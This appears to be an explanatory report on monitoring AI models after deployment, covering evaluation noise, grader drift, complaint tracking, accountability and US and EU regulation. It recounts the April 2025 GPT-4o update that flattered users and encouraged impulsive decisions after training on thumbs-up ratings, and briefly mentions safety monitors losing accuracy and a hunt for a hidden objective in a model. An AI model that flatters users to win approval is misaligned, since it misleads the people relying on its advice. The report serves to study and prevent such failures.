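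Running each task several times and averaging the scores reduces the noise from varying outputs. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success on each task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Averaging four answers per task then halves the variance of the overall score, but no number of repeats removes more than two-thirds of it, because the rest comes from which tasks the team happened to choose. That limit applies to claims about tasks in general. If a team only wants to know whether the service has changed on its own fixed tasks, it can ignore the variance from task choice. In this example, about 2,900 runs per version would then be enough to detect a three-point drop, so the team could run 500 tasks six times each.

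Related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the usual estimate, so achieving the precision implied by that estimate would take about nine times as much data. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the reported standard errors of typical language-model tests were 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, reanalysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

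Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, would make scores look steadier. Miller advises against this because it changes the model's behaviour, so the team would no longer be testing what its users receive.

### How user ratings helped to make a model flatter people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions.

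OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. After initial training, OpenAI asks a model to write responses, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring responses. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

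The release tests had much the same weakness. OpenAI's fixed evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. The trial used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so OpenAI was partly evaluating the model with the same signal that had shaped it.

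Users' approval of a model can rise while its advice gets worse. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 conversations, the user describes a bad plan. An honest model gets a thumbs-up in 30% of those conversations and 80% of the rest, or 750 in all. A flattering model gets 90% and 80%, or 810 in all. Replacing the honest model with the flattering one would raise approval from 75% to 81%, but the 100 users with bad plans would get bad advice.

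Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned with its tone than with sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then on Monday began restoring the previous version, a rollback that took about 24 hours. The quick reversal also left little time to collect ratings of the flattering model, which would have repeated the feedback loop if used to train its successor.

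OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and, for some updates, to let volunteers try a model early. Letting testers' judgement block a release addresses the failure most directly. Early trials by volunteers may miss sycophancy, because volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as other users do.

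### A design for monitoring

No single check would have caught all of these faults, so a team needs several that fail in different ways.

| Check | Fault it could have caught | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tasks on the public version, some with a pause of over an hour | Lost reasoning, brevity instruction | Situations that nobody put into the tasks |
| Symptom counts in a random sample of real answers | Foreign characters, repetition | Faults with no recognisable symptom |
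| Complaint rates for each route and version | Misrouted requests | Faults that users enjoy |
| Expert testers who can stop a release | Sycophancy | Rare faults |
| Staged release | Unpopular effort setting | Harm that takes months to appear |

OpenAI used several of these checks in October 2025, after users complained about Codex, its programming assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation. The Codex team's usual measures had shown no immediate sign of trouble. The team moved all OpenAI employees to the setup that customers used and removed more than 60 switches that turned features on or off. It also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had handled it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

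OpenAI found no single large fault in Codex. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, and an analysis of user retention gave this some support, so OpenAI retired those machines. A separate bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. More sessions had also grown so long that Codex had to replace the conversation with a summary, and accuracy fell each time. Comparing one month's average with the previous month's would have combined all of these effects.

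Complaint rates need the same breakdown. Suppose a service has 1.25 million sessions a day and receives two complaints per thousand, or 2,500 in all. Chance moves that total by about 50 from day to day. One route carries 10,000 of the sessions, and a fault doubles its complaints from 20 to 40. The total rises to 2,520, which is within its normal variation, but the increase is about 4.5 times the normal variation for that route.

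Comparing routes on the same day also helps the team tell a server fault from the effect of publicity. When angry posts about a product spread, more users complain, just as more worried parents went to emergency departments in 2009. Publicity should raise complaints on every route by about the same proportion, while a server fault raises them on one. The comparison is fair only if the routes handle similar work, so the team should assign some requests to routes at random.

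Reading real conversations is the most direct check and the most intrusive. The team can start with conversations that users report, because those users have chosen to share them, but it cannot use them to estimate how common a fault is. It needs a random sample for that. A program inside the protected system can search the sample for a few defined symptoms, such as a user repeating a request or the model undoing its own edit, and give engineers only the totals. The program should withhold totals for very small groups, where a count could identify someone. Engineers would read the conversations only with the user's permission.

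In a service with a million sessions a day, a staged release to a random 1% of users would produce about 10,000 sessions on the first day. That is enough to detect a three-percentage-point drop in success, if the team can measure success. A fault that appears only under special conditions takes longer to detect. For example, if 2% of sessions resume after an hour's pause, the first day includes only about 200 such sessions. A staged release can also miss a fault if the team uses the wrong measure, as when OpenAI tried its update on a small group first and measured approval.

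### When the grader changes

Teams often use another language model to grade thousands of open-ended answers. If the grader changes, the product's measured quality changes too.

The shift can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest model's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's. As with Google's flu estimates, correlation did not measure whether the numbers were too high or too low overall. All five model version changes tested moved the scores. Going from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered them by 133 points, so a school that made that switch would have seen its scores fall even if its students wrote as well as before.

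The shift is not always towards harsher marks, and it is not always a shift in level. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three models as graders of research proposals, and describe three ways in which a replacement can fail:

- **The level moves.** The new version of Qwen was more lenient overall. A team can correct this by calibrating new scores against old ones.
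- **The order changes.** If two proposals both scored 6 and now score 5 and 7, no formula based on the old score can produce both new ones. The team has to grade the old work again.
- **The scores stop distinguishing good from bad.** The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. The team should not use such a grader.

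The Mistral grader could still tell good from bad when it reviewed computer code, so a team needs to test a new grader on the kind of work the team does. Zhang and Yang propose that, before the new version scores anything important, the team audit about 200 gradings to identify which failure has occurred.

A grader can also change when its provider updates the model, so a fall in the product's score may come from either the product or the grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. The current grader rescores these answers repeatedly, mixed in with new ones. Suppose the product's average falls from 0.80 to 0.72. Changes to the product can't alter the stored answers, so if the anchors' average has also fallen by 0.08, the grader has probably become harsher. If the anchors' average has not changed,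 the product is the likelier cause.

Li runs a sequential alarm on each series. If the anchor alarm sounds before the product alarm, or within a set number of answers after it, the method identifies the grader as the cause. In tests on two public datasets, Li made a grader stricter by changing its instructions. With 200 anchors, one scored for every five new answers, and a wait of 300 answers after the product alarm, the method correctly identified the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second.

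A small anchor set can lead a team to mistake a change in the grader for a decline in the product. With only 50 anchors, scored once for every 20 new answers, Li's method attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the grader had changed. The product alarm used the faulty grader's scores and sounded long before the anchors had supplied enough evidence that the grader had changed. A team might have withdrawn a healthy product as a result. Li also found that an alarm on the overall average never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate alarms for each topic sometimes did.

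Sunkavalli found that grading the same 20 essays under the old and new versions would usually detect four of the five version changes. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. Scoring 100 essays by hand and using those scores to correct each version's average removed almost all of the false 133-point decline, but it did not make the graders accurate on individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap models wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. After correction it still misjudged about a quarter of them, wrongly failing 10% and wrongly passing 16%. Averaging several scores from the same model made its results more consistent but no more accurate.

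Anchors can miss errors that arise when the grader stays the same but the work it grades changes. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift. A grader whose scores matched people's on last year's conversations may not match them on new kinds of request or under a new company policy. Safety monitors, which check models for dangerous behaviour, are also prediction systems, and many are language models. They can lose accuracy as the models they watch change, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties they rely on are weakening.

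A team therefore needs people to grade a fresh random sample as well as the old anchors. Suppose the grader agreed with people on 95 of 100 answers at launch. This month it still agrees on 95 of the 100 anchors but on only 82 of 100 new answers. The grader has not changed, so going back to an earlier version would not help. The team should read the 18 disagreements, rewrite the grader's instructions to cover the new cases, and score the anchors again to check that agreement on them has not fallen. In experiments with two graders, *PromptOps* found that repeatedly revising the instructions could restore lost agreement, though the best timing and method depended on the grader and the budget.

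## Assign responsibility and let outsiders check

Detecting an error requires both the predictions and the outcomes. Finding its cause also requires the inputs and a record of what changed. Different organisations usually hold these, so a model can fail without any one of them having enough evidence to detect or explain the failure.

### Who can see what

The developer builds the model, and the deployer, such as a hospital, puts it to use.

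| Party | Can see | Usually cannot see | Should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Formula, training data, versions, complaints from all customers | What happened to each patient | Announce changes, keep old versions working, repair faults |
| Deployer | Outcomes, staff responses, local changes | The inside of the model, results elsewhere | Score predictions, pause the model |
| Users | Bad outputs as they happen | How common the fault is | Report what they see |
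| Outside researchers | Whatever the others release | Everything else | Recalculate the errors |

Epic had the formula for its first sepsis model, the hospitals using it had the patients' records, and nurses complained when alerts surged in 2020.

A third organization is involved when a hospital's software supplier rents a language model from another company. The hospital sees the outcomes and the supplier sees the requests, but only the model's developer knows when the model has changed, and it may not announce the change. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers do not know how customers use a model unless a deployer tracks this and tells them. Deployers may not know either, because some employees use AI services through personal accounts.

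### A workable division

The deployer should name one person as the model's owner, with a deputy for absences. The owner receives every alarm and decides what happens next, but doesn't have to be able to repair the model. A committee can set the rules, but one person should handle the alarms because a committee can't respond to them outside working hours.

The owner also needs the authority to switch the model off without asking the supplier or the manager who bought it. Staff should know in advance how to work without it, for example if a hospital pauses its sepsis alerts. A second person should approve switching the model back on, because the owner may be under pressure to restore it quickly.

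The owner keeps a log of changes and alarms. For the invented readmission model, it might read:

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Laboratory replaces its blood analyser | Laboratory runs 50 samples on both machines; results agree |
| 17 March | Supplier installs version 4.2 | Version 4.1 keeps running silently |
| 12 May | Error alarm for version 4.2 | Version 4.1's errors are normal on the same patients; owner switches back |
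| 1 September | Review date | Owner renews or withdraws approval |

Without the log, the team investigating in May might not know that two things had changed in March. Comparing the silent version with the live one suggests that the update caused the problem rather than the analyser, because both versions used the new analyser's results.

Approval should expire on the review date unless the owner renews it. Otherwise the date is easy to ignore, as happened with Google's plan to update Flu Trends every year.

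The contract should give the hospital advance notice of changes, access to the previous version and the right to publish its own results. It should also require the supplier to tell each customer when others report the same fault, because one hospital can't tell on its own whether a problem is local.

A small hospital may not have enough staff for all this, but several can share the work. By the earlier calculation, one hospital doing ten expert reviews a week needs six months to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15%. Five such hospitals could detect it in about five weeks if the model is failing in the same way at all of them.

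### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4 (Rao and colleagues, March 2026) collects practitioners' accounts of why monitoring is difficult. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside specialists and one for 157 people. These attendance figures add up to 216, but the report gives a total of more than 250. Two reviewers sorted statements from participants and passages from 87 papers by subject.

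Many of the difficulties also arise in disease surveillance. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how to measure drift when a team keeps intervening to correct it. They lacked reliable outcome data, and some effects take a long time to appear. One asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and others wanted thresholds that would trigger a review.

Participants thought developers paid too little attention to how people and AI systems change each other's behaviour. They also warned that automatic pop-up surveys mostly get answers from unhappy users.

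Incentives were another obstacle. Participants said that companies feel pressure to move fast, that customers may not pay extra for monitoring, and that firms have little reason to report incidents. One participant asked how far anyone could trust a company's internal compliance checks. The open questions included "Who should do monitoring?"

Rao and colleagues record these problems but do not prescribe methods, thresholds or a division of duties. Their participants were already interested in monitoring, so the report cannot show what share of hospitals or companies monitor their models after launch. Leest and colleagues' focus groups were too small to show this either.

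### US rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software only if it legally counts as a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices. The law excludes administrative software and some software that advises health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its advice. A hospital's readmission model could fall outside the FDA's authority, depending on what it does and how it presents its results.

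Makers of all devices must report adverse events, such as injuries a device may have caused, and run a quality management system. These duties can miss silent degradation. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 13%, people might not trace any single injury to the change.

FDA's system assumes that a device will stay largely the same after authorisation, and a maker generally needs a new submission for changes that could affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law allows an exception for changes that FDA has reviewed in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan". FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance, recommends that a plan cover three things:

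- the changes the maker intends to make;
- how it will develop, test and introduce them;
- their likely effects.

The guidance is not binding, and a maker that doesn't intend to change its device doesn't need a plan. A maker with a plan has to measure how well the modified device performs, but it proposes its own tests and pass marks for FDA to review.

These plans cover changes to the model, but not accuracy lost because the patients have changed. A plan may not speed up the repair either. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to make changes exactly as planned, so a repair that nobody foresaw may still need a new submission.

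In its September 2025 *Request For Public Comment*, the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including which metrics and data sources organisations use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they define and respond to a loss of performance. The request created no duties, and comments closed on 1 December 2025. The American Hospital Association urged the FDA to pursue risk-based standards for vendors and developers. Congress separately ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance after deployment.

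On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the forms of monitoring under consideration, including repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs. The FDA also asked who should do the monitoring, how device makers should detect changes in another company's model, and whether stronger monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before launch. Accepting more uncertainty would be risky unless someone had first shown that the monitoring could detect a failure in time.

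FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and does not change policy. The paper drew hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Separate guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives has been in draft since January 2025, and FDA has made finishing it a priority for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

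The FDA has therefore not set a general requirement to measure drift, although it can require it for a particular type of device. In a presentation on generative AI, the FDA gave a performance monitoring plan as an example of what it might require.

### The European duty to monitor after sale

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty to monitor on the provider, the company that places a system on the market. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* currently applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring. Providers must have a written monitoring plan, and must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements and, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems.

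Article 72 does not specify an error measure, a baseline, a sample size, a threshold or how often to check. A provider could try to satisfy it by reporting a correlation, a measure on which Flu Trends looked good even in its worst winter. Deployers "may" provide the data, but the article does not itself oblige a hospital or bank to share outcomes with the provider. It also does not require providers to publish their results.

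The European Commission is expected to provide more detail, but later and in a weaker form than first planned. The original text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, called for a legally binding act by 2 February 2026 with a template for the plan and a list of what it must include. The amended text calls for guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

The main duties for high-risk systems also start later. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The monitoring is meant to check compliance with these duties, so there will be little to check until they begin. If the Commission meets its deadline, providers whose duties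 begin in December 2027 will have the template for three months before then.

### What Google's secrecy cost

Outsiders could detect Flu Trends' errors without seeing inside the model because Google's estimates and the CDC's figures were both public. Finding the cause was much harder without knowing which search terms the model used.

Google's critics tried to identify the search terms behind its flu estimates using Google Correlate, a public service that found searches whose popularity rose and fell with a given set of figures. The service offered only national data, whereas Google had chosen its terms by how well they matched flu in each region. It also did not return any of the few example terms that Google had published. Those examples did not seem to follow either CDC's figures or Google's estimates closely, and the critics suspected that Google had disguised the real terms, though nobody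 has confirmed this.

Only Google had the real list of search terms and the weekly counts for each, which were needed to test the rival explanations for the overestimates. With that data, outside researchers could have compared the terms that Google's new search features suggested to users with the terms they didn't suggest. If only the suggested terms had become more popular after June 2011, the features would be the likely cause of the early bias. If both groups had risen together during the heavy news coverage of winter 2012–13, news would be a better explanation for the larger error.

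### Reasons for secrecy, and what to release anyway

Google had good reason to keep its search logs private, because a person's searches can reveal an illness, but a weekly national count of a common search does not identify anyone. Conversations with language models are harder to share safely. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that the times and details in an incident report can identify a user, and that companies may not legally share logs of personal data without consent. Companies can still publish totals for large groups.

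Publishing a model's inputs can also distort them, as happened when the *New York Times* printed one of Google's search terms. People with something to gain might distort them deliberately, as political campaigns have manipulated Twitter to make their candidates trend. These risks are a reason to delay publication rather than keep the inputs secret permanently. When Google replaced its first model in 2009, it could have published the 30 or so terms it dropped without exposing the live model. A bank can publish how much fraud its filter missed, though it shouldn't reveal which signs the filter uses to detect fraud.

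A formula can be a valuable trade secret, but disclosing a version number and an error rate reveals little about it. As a compromise, developers could share more sensitive details with only the regulator. FDA's 2026 discussion paper suggests a voluntary file in which the developer of a general-purpose model would give the agency confidential information to use when it reviews devices built on that model. Hospitals and independent researchers would still not see this information, which can make their own checks less effective. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams looked for a hidden objective in a model, and the team without access to the training data failed to find it.

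A useful public record can be short. For one month, a hospital might publish:

| Item | Readmission model |
|---|---|
| Model version | 4.2, installed 17 March |
| Patients discharged | 4,000 |
| Predicted readmissions | 480 |
| Known readmissions | 590 |
| Patients with unknown outcomes | 120 |
| Readmissions predicted from last year's rate | 560 |

Anyone can calculate from these figures that between 590 and 710 patients returned. The model therefore predicted at least 110 too few, or 2.75 per 100 patients, which is over the limit of 2 that the team set before launch. Using last year's rate would have given a more accurate total. The table contains no patient records and no part of the formula.

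Published scores can create bad incentives too. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people have a reason to improve it. A hospital could make its model look better by tracing fewer of the patients who went elsewhere, because it would then find fewer readmissions the model missed. The number of unknown outcomes should therefore always appear beside the model's error, and an outside auditor should trace a random sample of those outcomes.
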